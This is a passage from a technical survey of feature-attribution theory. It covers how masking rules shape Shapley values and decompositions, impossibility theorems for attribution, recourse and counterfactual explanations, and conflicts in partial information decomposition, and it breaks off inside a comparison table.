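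Even the equal division is between the premise and the question, so it doesn't separate the effect of the premise from the effect of the model's memory. The model uses what it learned in training to read the premise too, so the 3 that the premise adds by itself already depends on memory. Separating the two effects would require the score of a model that sees the premise but has learned nothing, and masking words in a prompt can't provide that score.

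## Counterexamples in which the same axioms give different explanations

The uniqueness proofs and the split between premise and question both take the value function v as given. But the masking rule determines v, so two researchers who accept the same axioms and study the same model can still get different explanations by using different masking rules. A function of two variables is enough to show how this happens.

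### A variable and its copy

The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both have a mean of 0. We want to explain the model's output of 1 at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

Marginal masking averages over the masked variables without using the values of the visible ones, while conditional masking takes those values into account. Here the two methods give different scores only when x₂ is visible and x₁ is masked. Marginal masking then averages x₁ over all the data and gives a score of 0. Under conditional masking, x₁ has to equal its copy, x₂, so the score is 1.

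| Visible variables | v, marginal masking | v, conditional masking |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are (1, 0) with marginal masking and (0.5, 0.5) with conditional masking. Both pairs satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, each for its own game. x₂ is a null player in the marginal game, so it must get 0, while the variables are interchangeable in the conditional game, so symmetry requires equal scores. For AND interactions, marginal masking gives a single effect of 1 for x₁, while conditional masking gives 1 for each variable and −1 for the pair, as if the model computed "x₁ or x₂".

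The two variables don't have to be exact copies of each other. Gevaert and Saeys explain the same function when the two variables follow normal distributions with variance 1 and correlation σ. At our input, the conditional Shapley values are 1 − σ/2 and σ/2, so a correlation of 0.6 gives 0.7 and 0.3.

With marginal masking, the null player axiom guarantees a score of zero to any feature that is completely disconnected from the model's output, but with conditional masking it does not. This difference is easy to overlook. Frye and colleagues state the guarantee for all such features, even though their own method uses conditional masking.

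### Many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that, because of such differences, the uniqueness theorem does not justify using any particular method. Shapley's axioms constrain the game v, but people tend to read them as constraints on the model f.

In a test on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features each, a linear model used only three of the features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional masking gave nonzero scores to the other seven, while masking with a single baseline gave them zero.

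Conditional masking is also hard to estimate. If no other patient has exactly the same body mass index, only the patient's own record matches it. When this is true of every feature, making any one feature visible already produces the full output, so all ten features get equal scores whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would cause this. Averaging over similar patients instead of identical ones helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

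In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y, and the data contain the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. Raising y always raises the output, but the conditional Shapley value of y is 16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1). The value falls as y rises from 0 to 1 because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 in these data, so a low y is a sign of a high x.

They also report that conditional masking violates linearity, but their example compares explanations with different lists of features. They explain y² with y as the only feature, x with x as the only feature, and y² + x with both. If we include both features throughout, each feature gets about 11.25 for y², 2 for x and 13.25 for the sum, as linearity requires. The apparent violation comes from the credit that conditional masking gives to features the function doesn't use.

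Even marginal masking has more than one version. We can fill in the masked variables from a single row of the data, or draw each one independently. Suppose the model is x₁x₂ and the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. At (1, 1), using single rows gives a fully masked score of 0.5 and Shapley values of 0.25 each. Drawing the variables independently lowers the fully masked score to 0.25 and raises the Shapley values to 0.375 each.

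Scores can also depend on the order in which a network computes a function. Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, applies the Shapley value layer by layer. For x₁x₂x₃, with a baseline of 0 and all inputs equal to 1, it gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first. Applying the Shapley value to the whole function gives each variable 1/3.

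To remedy this, Sundararajan and Najmi state the axioms for f itself. For methods that compare an input with one baseline, they add demand monotonicity, which requires that raising a feature not lower its score if the output never falls as that feature rises. Together with efficiency, linearity, symmetry, affine scale invariance and a score of zero for ignored features, this axiom selects the Shapley value with baseline masking. Replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality selects Integrated Gradients. Proportionality requires scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

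This theorem covers the step from f to v that Shapley's theorem leaves out, but it still takes the baseline as given. Sundararajan and Najmi see some advantage in being free to choose the baseline. For someone refused a loan, we could choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that only features the applicant can change receive any credit.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

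Whether the copied variable should get 0 or 0.5 depends on what we want to explain. An auditor may need to know that a loan model does not use a certain feature, and a score of 0.5 for that feature would wrongly suggest a violation. This is Sundararajan and Najmi's main argument for explaining the model.

The argument for explaining the data begins with marginal masking, which tests the model on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, though such inputs never occur. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the marginal Shapley values of a linear model as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its mean. For 11x₁ − 10x₂, this formula gives scores of 11 and −10, yet the model makes the same prediction as f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ on every real input. Conditional masking gives (0.5, 0.5) for both models because it tests them only on inputs that can occur.

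A feature that the model ignores can also matter through its correlation with one that the model uses. Researchers disagree about whether such a feature deserves credit. Gevaert and Saeys call this the indirect influence debate, and think the answer depends on how the explanation will be used. For example, if a lender removed ethnicity from a model but kept postcodes, an auditor looking for indirect discrimination would not want ethnicity to get zero credit automatically.

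However, conditional scores are weak evidence for that purpose, because a model that uses x₁, one that uses x₂, and one that uses their average all get (0.5, 0.5). Anyone who plans to edit an input, such as by deleting a word from a prompt, will create combinations outside the data and needs to know how the model responds to them. Marginal or baseline masking suits that question better, provided the replacement values resemble the planned edit.

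### Causal masking and cc-Shapley

Unlike either kind of average, a third kind of masking takes account of which variable causes which. It sets the visible variables by intervention and lets the others change in response. The Shapley values can then depend on the causal direction, even when the function and the data are the same. If x₁ causes its copy x₂, setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ unchanged, and the Shapley values are (1, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

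Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, explain a real-world outcome Y instead of a model's output. In their main example, 15% of patients have diabetes. A patient ignores instructions and eats breakfast before a blood test, and the measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a patient with G = 140 and C = 100, their equation implies these probabilities of diabetes:

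| What we know | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.15 |
| C | 0.15 |
| G | 0.61 |
| C and G | 0.02 |

The large breakfast accounts for the high glucose, so learning about it lowers the probability of diabetes. The ordinary Shapley values are −0.30 for C and 0.17 for G. Martin and Haufe object that a reader could take the −0.30 to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

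Their cc-Shapley value ("cc" stands for causal context) measures the importance of a feature X in the context of a set of other features S as

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

where E is the average and do(S) means that we set the features in S by intervention instead of observing them. It then averages over contexts with Shapley's weights. If we set glucose artificially, it no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes, and C has no importance in that context either. The cc-Shapley values are therefore 0 for C and 0.17 for G. In general, any feature that has no unblocked path to the outcome in the causal graph gets 0. This is another version of the null player axiom, and it differs from the one for functions, because the best predictor of diabetes in this example does use C.

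The method gives up symmetry and, in general, efficiency. For our patient, the predicted probability falls from 0.15 to 0.02, but the only nonzero score is +0.17, so the scores don't explain why the prediction is low. The −0.30 does help explain it, since a doctor who learns about the breakfast should become less worried. Efficiency also fails for the copied variable. If x₁ causes both x₂ and an outcome equal to x₁, the cc-Shapley values are 1 and 0.5.

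A second synthetic example supports the method more strongly. High body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both affect two blood sugar measurements. But when body mass index was high, its ordinary Shapley values were negative, whereas its cc-Shapley values were positive. The ordinary values would badly mislead someone looking for causes of diabetes.

Other causal versions give different results. One that intervenes on every feature scores both breakfast and glucose 0, because neither causes diabetes. If we keep the interventions but explain the trained model instead of the outcome, breakfast gets a negative score again. All of these methods need a causal graph, and Martin and Haufe acknowledge that finding one often takes expert knowledge. Their method also requires two fitted models for every feature and context.

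### Every decomposition comes from a masking rule

These examples belong to a general pattern. Gevaert and Saeys describe masking by removal operators. For each set of variables T, the operator P_T turns f into a function that doesn't depend on the variables in T, and removing nothing leaves f as it was. They define an additive decomposition as a way of writing

f = Σ g_S, summed over all sets S,

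where each part g_S depends only on the variables in S. They prove that every additive decomposition comes from some family of removal operators, through the same alternating sum that produces AND interactions.

To see why, we can start with any decomposition of f and define P_T(f) as the sum of the parts that contain no variable from T. This function doesn't depend on the variables in T, and it equals f when T is empty, so these are valid removal operators. Removing every variable outside S then leaves the sum of the parts whose variables all belong to S. We already know that such equations have exactly one solution, so Möbius inversion returns the original parts.

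Choosing a decomposition is therefore equivalent to choosing a masking rule. But the rule need not be sensible. For example, we could assign all of f to the set of all variables and make every other part zero. The corresponding rule returns 0 whenever we mask any variable, whatever the model or the data. The theorem allows this rule, so we need further conditions to exclude it.

### Axioms on the function itself

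Gevaert and Saeys propose functional axioms, which constrain how a method treats f rather than v. They call xᵢ an independent variable of f if changing xᵢ alone never changes the output. Such a variable can still be statistically dependent on other inputs, as in the copy example, where x₂ is an independent variable but is perfectly correlated with x₁. This definition also differs from the variable independence axiom for prompts, which concerns score differences between equivalent prompts.

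- Functional null: every group that contains an independent variable of f gets 0.
- Functional dummy: if f is the sum of a function of xᵢ and a function of the other variables, the score of xᵢ depends only on xᵢ, and every larger group containing xᵢ gets 0.
- Functional symmetry: if swapping two variables never changes f, and they have equal values, they get equal scores.
- Functional anonymity: relabelling the variables only relabels the scores.

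The conditional Shapley value violates functional null in the copy example, but the marginal Shapley value satisfies it because masking a variable that f ignores does not change the output. Conditional masking also creates interactions in models that have none. For f = x₁ + x₂ and the correlated normal variables, the interaction is −σ(x₁ + x₂), where σ is the correlation. At (1, 1) with σ = 0.6, this equals −1.2. Gevaert and Saeys print σ for this interaction because of an error in the conditional averages.

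A linear decomposition that satisfies functional null includes an interaction only if f cannot be written without it. Suppose f is a sum of functions, none of which uses both x₁ and x₂. Each function ignores x₁ or x₂, so the pair's effect in it is 0. By linearity, the pair's effect in f is also 0. Linearity is necessary here. Functional dummy does not imply functional null, since a method that always gives each single variable a score of 1 satisfies only the first.

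Functional symmetry is harder to satisfy, even with baseline masking. If f = x₁ + x₂, both inputs are 1 and the baseline is (0, 0.5), the scores are 1 and 0.5. Marginal masking also gives unequal scores when the variables have different averages. Unequal scores seem reasonable if they are meant to measure departures from what is normal. Gevaert and Saeys present their axioms as descriptions of how methods behave, not as requirements for every method.

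### Zero averages and reference points

Functional null still leaves many decompositions. Two classical ones each use a condition that selects a single answer:

- The anchored decomposition fixes a reference point. Every part other than the constant must be zero whenever one of its variables has its reference value.
- Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), in its classical form, treats the variables as independent. Every part other than the constant must average to zero over each of its variables.

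The uniqueness proofs for the anchored decomposition and functional ANOVA work the same way. In the anchored decomposition, setting all variables outside T to their reference values removes every part that contains one of them, leaving only the parts within T. In functional ANOVA, averaging over the variables outside T does the same. Möbius inversion then determines each part. The anchored decomposition corresponds to baseline masking, and averaging it over random reference points gives functional ANOVA.

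The choice between these conditions can determine whether an interaction exists. The table shows the parts of x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) when each variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Decomposition | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anchored at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ANOVA, independent variables | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ANOVA, variables equal 80% of the time | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

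The last row uses a generalized version of functional ANOVA for dependent inputs. Each part must be orthogonal to every function of a smaller set of its own variables, meaning their product averages to zero. The pair's effect must therefore average to zero among inputs with the same x₁ and among inputs with the same x₂. In the example, this effect is 0.1 when the variables agree and −0.4 when they differ. Among inputs with x₁ = 0, its average is 0.8·0.1 − 0.2·0.4 = 0.

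*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit form of this decomposition for variables with finitely many categories. It builds each part from functions whose values are 1, −1 or 0 divided by the probability of the visible combination. The effect of −0.4 is four times as large in magnitude as the effect of 0.1 because each disagreeing combination is a quarter as likely as each agreeing one. Solving a linear system then gives each function's coefficient in the decomposition.

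The solution is unique if and only if every combination of categories has a positive probability. In that case, a variable the model ignores gets no credit just because it is correlated with one the model uses. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are equal 80% of the time, the decomposition of f = x₁ at (1, 1) has a constant of 0.5, an effect of 0.5 for x₁ and an effect of 0 for x₂. Conditional Shapley values divide the same 0.5 into 0.35 for x₁ and 0.15 for x₂.

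When x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, some combinations of their values never occur, and the decomposition is no longer unique. The functions x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ are the same on all the data, so we can assign the effect of 0.5 to either variable or divide it between them. Ferrere and colleagues call this an arbitrary attribution choice. Their algorithm goes through the variables in a fixed order and skips any function that adds nothing new, so the copy listed first gets the whole effect. They tested it on the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, with x₃ always equal to x₂. The algorithm gave x₃ no effect, although the formula uses it. Listing x₃ before x₂ would have given x₂ no effect instead.

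Ferrere and colleagues attribute this non-uniqueness to the data, not to their method, and propose looking for a criterion, such as sparsity, to choose among the valid decompositions. Real data sets normally lack some combinations of feature values. For example, one of their data sets describes mushrooms by 22 features, which have about 10¹⁴ possible combinations, and it contains at most 8,124 of them.

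Prompts are an even more extreme case, since few combinations of ten words occur in any text. The AND interactions that Ren and colleagues and Lou and colleagues compute with baseline values avoid this problem because they are the parts of an anchored decomposition, which needs no data distribution once the baseline is fixed. They are also 0 for any group containing a word that the model ignores. But changing only the baseline embedding, with the same model and prompt, can turn an interaction of 1 into 0, as in the first two rows of the table.

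## Impossibility proofs for axioms that cannot hold together

When two explanations differ only because of the masking rule, we can choose the rule that suits the question. In other cases, no choice of rule helps because the axioms conflict.

Many impossibility proofs rest on two cases that one axiom requires us to treat alike and another requires us to treat differently. In the shortest such proof, we train two models on data in which x₂ always equals x₁. The first model uses only x₁ and the second uses only x₂, so they predict equally well. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second, but a stable ranking must be the same for all equally good models. The only way to avoid the conflict is to leave the two variables tied.

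*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this for any features that equally good models rank in opposite orders, and the proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean. The paper avoids the problem by averaging attributions over many trained models, so that interchangeable features get about the same score. However, the average doesn't describe any single model, and an auditor usually has to check the specific model in use.

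### Efficiency and weak dependence

Many neural networks compute piecewise-linear functions. Their inputs fall into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, called the bias. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proposes that attributions should depend only on the region's weights and bias, not on where in the region the input lies, because the model responds to each feature in the same way throughout the region. The paper calls this weak dependence. The gradient satisfies it because it consists only of the region's weights.

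Efficiency, in its usual form, is incompatible with weak dependence. Weak dependence keeps every attribution fixed as the input moves within a region, but the output generally changes, and efficiency requires the sum of the attributions to change with it.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove the conflict for completeness, their looser form of efficiency, which only requires that we can calculate the output from the attributions and the input. With D features, a linear piece has D weights and one bias, and their proof argues that we can't recover these D + 1 numbers from D attributions. Strictly, this step also needs the attributions to vary continuously with the parameters, since otherwise we could store two numbers in one by interleaving their digits. This gap matters little in practice, because nobody would want such an explanation. The conflict with completeness disappears for networks without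 biases.

The function below is a continuous version of their example:

f = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·max(x₁ − 1, 0) − 2·max(x₂ − 1, 0).

When both inputs are above 1, it simplifies to 3x₁ + x₂. The attributions from Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, still vary within that region:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
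| (4, 4) | 16 | 3, 1 | 10, 6 |

This function has no interactions, so efficiency and the dummy axiom allow only one set of scores. Srinivas and Fleuret find the scores in the first row counter-intuitive because the output is more sensitive to x₁ there, but that sensitivity is the gradient, which describes the effect of a further small change. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1.5 added more to the output than raising x₁ did.

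Their way out is to give the biases inside the network attributions too:

f(x) = Σ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bₖ·∂f/∂bₖ.

In the example, two hidden units each have a bias of −1, and their bias terms are −2 and 2 throughout the region. At (4, 4) the formula gives 12 + 4 − 2 + 2 = 16, and at (1.5, 1.5) it gives 4.5 + 1.5 − 2 + 2 = 6. The gradients and bias terms stay fixed within the region and still recover the output.

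A large network has far more bias terms than anyone could read, and two networks can compute the same function with different biases, so an explanation that lists them violates implementation invariance. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret add the bias terms to the pixel scores to make one picture, called FullGrad, and they acknowledge that the impossibility result applies again to this picture. FullGrad still did well in their tests. When they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, the network's output changed least with FullGrad's ranking. To turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, they had to combine the terms differently.

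### Efficient attributions and local behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that people may do no better than guessing when they take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, as they often do. The result applies to any method that satisfies efficiency and a form of linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. This linearity axiom says that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

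The theorem applies to continuous features and to model classes that can combine any behaviour of interest near the input with piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Some of the baseline must lie outside this neighbourhood of the input. Under these conditions, every local behaviour is compatible with every attribution. Three models of a single feature illustrate this, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Each is linear between the values listed.

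| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Efficiency requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), which depends on the distant baseline. Near the input, model A rises and model B falls, but both have an attribution of 1. Someone who sees only that number and answers "rising" with probability p will be right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. In the general theorem, the worst-case accuracies on the two kinds of model add up to at most 1.

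Model C has an attribution of 0, although its output is as sensitive to the feature as model A's. An attribution near zero therefore doesn't show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The gradient gives the right answer for all three models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes.

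A worst case might be rare, so they also average over simple models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a follows a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time, provided the baseline average of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1. For n = 2, the rate is 31% if the baseline values are −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers, but only 2% if every baseline value is 0.775. The result therefore needs a further condition, such as baseline values that average to zero.

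Their experiments are better evidence about trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image, and took 20 test inputs from each. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the correct answers, they varied each feature by up to 10% of its range and ran the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. On tabular data, the gradient and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

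Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model at many nearby inputs instead of using an attribution. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, a large change can't be confined to a very small range of inputs, so random queries will eventually find it. In their example, about 20,000 runs detect whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

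Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, interpret the theorem to mean that, without restrictions on the model, a large positive attribution doesn't establish that a feature matters. That seems right, but the experiments suggest that ordinary training doesn't impose the necessary restrictions, at least on small networks.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to masked words, which are either visible or not and so have no neighbourhood, but a similar loss of information occurs. The three-feature example has Shapley values of 3.33, 4.33 and 1.33, and so does an additive game in which the features contribute these amounts independently. Masking only feature 3 lowers the full output by 4 in the example and by 1.33 in the additive game. The complete list of AND interactions distinguishes the two games because it determines every masked score.

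### Recourse and robustness

When a model refuses someone a loan, they may want to know what to change. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, drop efficiency and linearity and require only that an attribution method be recourse sensitive. This means that whenever the user can reach their goal by moving the input at most a distance δ, the attributions point towards a change that achieves it. If several directions work, the attributions may point in any of them.

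Fokkema and colleagues want attributions to tell people how to change their input to achieve a goal. Pointing to the nearest input that achieves the goal is enough to satisfy this condition. They also want attributions to be robust, meaning they vary continuously with the input, so that two nearly identical applicants don't get opposite advice. They prove that for any nontrivial goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no method satisfies both conditions.

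The model f(x) = x² is enough to prove that the sign of a continuous attribution cannot always tell a user which way to move x. Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. Moving right works if x is at least −0.25, and moving left works if x is at most 0.25. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must be 0 somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though both would work.

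A more realistic case is a website that checks profile pictures. It accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness, and the model's score is the squared difference between their average brightness. When the averages are equal, making the background lighter or darker would raise the score. For one such picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave flat attribution maps, none of which indicated a change that would work.

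Conversely, methods that return the nearest acceptable input provide recourse, but their advice can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. If a classifier rejects every point inside a circle, all directions out from the centre are equally short, and tiny moves from the centre in opposite directions lead to opposite advice. Whether recourse and continuity conflict in this example depends on how far the user can move. A user able to cross the whole circle could follow the same advice, "go right", from every point inside it.

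Fokkema and colleagues discuss several ways around the theorem:

- If the accepted inputs form a convex set, each rejected input has a single nearest accepted one, and pointing to it is both robust and recourse sensitive. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few neural networks would.
- The method could list every direction that works. For x², the list would contain "left", then both directions, then "right", and a suitable definition of continuity for sets makes robustness easier to satisfy.
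- We could tolerate the jumps. In the classification setting, the inputs at which they occur have zero volume, but everyone close to such an input has a neighbour who gets very different advice.

If they had to choose between the two axioms, they would keep recourse, since stable advice is little use if it doesn't work. Listing the directions seems the best of these options when the list is short, because the conflict comes from having to give one answer when two are correct.

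### Incompatible axioms for counterfactual explanations

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* considers explainers that return sets of feature values instead of attributions. It covers all classifiers with finitely many features and values. It states nine axioms and proves that seven combinations of them are incompatible. Any other combination is possible, unless it includes one axiom but leaves out another that follows from it.

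Its running example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend. On hot days it chooses the beach. It chooses the mountain on mild days if the friend likes climbing, and on freezing days if the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema.

Suppose it is freezing and the friend likes reading, so the decision is the cinema. Success requires that an explanation always exists, feasibility that it names only values of the present input, and sceptical validity that the decision changes however those values change. But the decision is still the cinema if the temperature changes to mild, if the activity changes to climbing, or if the two change to mild and skiing. No set of the input's values satisfies sceptical validity, so the three axioms are incompatible.

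Another conflict involves equivalence, which requires inputs with the same decision to have the same explanations. A mild day with a friend who likes skiing also leads to the cinema, but this input shares no values with the first. If an explanation may contain only values of the input it explains, the only explanation the two inputs can share is the empty set, which the non-triviality axiom excludes.

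A third conflict arises when explanations must contain only new values (novelty) and every input containing those values must get a different decision (strong validity). For example, a classifier might check whether two yes-or-no features are equal, with "no, no" as the current input. The only new value for each feature is "yes", but "yes, yes" gets the same decision as "no, no". No set of new values can guarantee a different decision, so success fails again.

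The paper then matches five compatible sets of axioms to five families of explainers. An explainer satisfies the axioms in a table row if and only if all its explanations are of the kind described in that row.

| Family | What an explanation contains | Axioms | Always exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reasons | Values that every input with this decision has | Coreness, non-triviality | No |
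| Sceptical necessary reasons | Present values whose change always alters this decision | Feasibility, sceptical validity | No |
| Global sufficient reasons | Values that never occur with this decision | Strong validity | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reasons | New values that never occur with this decision | Novelty, strong validity | No |
| Credulous sufficient reasons | New values that alter the decision for this input | Novelty, weak validity | Yes |

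Nearly all existing counterfactual explainers belong to the last family. For the friend who likes reading on a freezing day, "skiing" is such an explanation, because the decision would change to the mountain if the friend liked skiing instead. Skiers still go to the cinema on mild days, so the explanation does not show that skiing always leads to the mountain. The first two families give shorter explanations with stronger guarantees, but they give none for some inputs.

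### Starting from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond to such conflicts by giving up most of the usual axioms, which they consider too restrictive. If a model depends on only one feature, efficiency and the null player axiom determine every attribution. Adding linearity also determines the attributions for sums of such models. They show that for a smooth model with little curvature, any method satisfying these axioms must be close to Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's value by the model's slope with respect to that feature. They suspect that the known defects of Gradient × Input, such as highlighting edges in images, may carry over to other methods that satisfy the axioms.

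The argument is weaker for models with strong interactions. For the model x₁x₂, with a baseline of 0 and both inputs equal to 1, Gradient × Input attributes 1 to each variable, for a total of 2, but efficiency requires a total of 1. The bound also assumes that attributions change little whenever the model's outputs change little, and Integrated Gradients violates this assumption. Adding sin(n(x₁ − x₂))/n to a model changes its outputs by at most 1/n, but at the same input it raises the attribution of x₁ by 1 and lowers that of x₂ by 1.

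Plausible changes to the axioms can produce contradictions. For example, a modified axiom might give a feature zero attribution whenever the output is flat around the input. This conflicts with efficiency for a model that outputs 0 when x₁ is negative and 1 otherwise, if x₁ is negative at the baseline. At an input far to the right of the step, the output is flat in every direction, so all attributions would be 0, but efficiency requires them to add up to 1.

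Another change requires equal attributions whenever swapping two features' values never alters the model's output, even if the values differ. If a model counts how many of its two inputs are nonnegative, and the inputs are 1 and −1, this axiom gives each feature 0.5. Efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom instead give the first feature 1 and the second 0.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and the requirement that small changes in the model's outputs have small effects on the attributions. They start with the simplest models, which equal 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside. We can approximate any continuous model by adding up boxes of different heights, and once we have chosen attributions for every box, linearity gives the attributions for the sum. In the limit, each attribution is a weighted integral of the model's outputs, such as a weighted average.

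For two features between 0 and 1, the paper's first choice for the boxes gives x₁ the average output when x₁ is held fixed and x₂ varies evenly, which is the known partial dependence plot. But for the model f = x₁, it gives x₂ an attribution of 0.5, although the model ignores x₂. Subtracting the model's overall average from each attribution corrects this, and the framework allows that too. The framework therefore avoids the contradictions by leaving the weights open, and choosing them raises the same questions that the axioms were supposed to answer.

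### Dividing information among sources

Partial information decomposition is a related problem with its own impossibility results. It divides the mutual information between several sources and a target into information that is redundant (available from more than one source), unique to one source, or synergistic (available only from sources in combination). Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the sources reduce uncertainty about the target.

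Partial information decomposition has fewer equations than unknowns, unlike AND interactions, where the numbers match and the solution is unique. Two sources give four unknown parts and three equations, and three sources give 18 parts and seven equations (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025, *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*). Further axioms have to determine the rest.

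The identity axiom requires that when the target is a copy of two sources, their redundant information equals the mutual information between them. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that the axiom was a response to an earlier measure, which gave nonzero redundancy for a copy of two independent sources. Most people also want every part of the decomposition to be nonnegative, since a negative amount of information is hard to interpret. For two sources, *Quantifying unique information* (2013) constructs a decomposition that satisfies both conditions.

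*Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proves that this is impossible for three sources. In the proof, the first two sources are independent fair coin flips, the third records whether they differ, and the target is a copy of all three.

1. Any two sources determine the third, so the target contains 2 bits.
2. Any two sources are independent, and the target is equivalent to a copy of them. By the identity axiom, they have no redundant information.
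3. Each source shares 1 bit with the other two taken together, because those two determine it. The identity axiom makes this bit redundant.
4. Step 3 applies to each of the three sources, which gives three separate parts of 1 bit.

These parts add up to 3 bits, but the total is only 2, so another part must be negative.

Matthias and colleagues show that this proof needs the identity axiom only for independent sources, and that the conflict persists for any larger number of sources. They also point out that Rauh and colleagues assumed re-encoding invariance without stating it. Under this assumption, relabelling the values of a variable does not change the parts. Step 2 uses it to treat the target as a copy of two sources.

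Their main theorem shows, without using the identity axiom, that nonnegative parts and re-encoding invariance conflict with the target chain rule. Under that rule, the redundancy about a two-part target equals the redundancy about the first part plus the redundancy about the second part given the first. The conflict appears even when the sources are two fair coins, X and Y, and the target consists of X and a bit Z that records whether the coins differ.

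| Order | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Z | 0, because Y says nothing about X | 0, because source X adds nothing once we know X | 0 |
| Z, then X | 0, because neither coin alone says anything about Z | 1, because either coin reveals X once we know Z | 1 |

The totals differ depending on the order in which we list the parts of the target, although that order shouldn't matter. Ordinary mutual information satisfies all three principles, so this conflict is more surprising than the one over the identity axiom, which was always disputed.

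Other recent work questions whether the parts should add up in the usual way. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems of three sources that have identical parts but different total information, so no rule for adding up the parts can give the correct total for both. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) changes the summation rule to remove the extra bit in the example of Rauh and colleagues, but its remedy is for the case of three variables and a target that is a copy of them.

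The measures of uniqueness, redundancy and synergy that Aghilar and colleagues use for features avoid the conflict because they don't have to add up to the output, and because uniqueness is negative if the feature makes the prediction worse in some context. Negative values are easier to accept here than for amounts of information, because a feature can lead a model to a wrong prediction.

### Which axioms conflict

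Several conflicts in the table also depend on a third axiom or a condition, given in brackets.

| Axiom | What it protects | Conflicting axiom | What it protects | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Agreement with the model in use | Stability (no ties allowed) | The same ranking for equally good models | *The Attribution Impossibility* |
| Efficiency | A full account of the output | Weak dependence | The same explanation wherever the model has the same weights | Srinivas and Fleuret |
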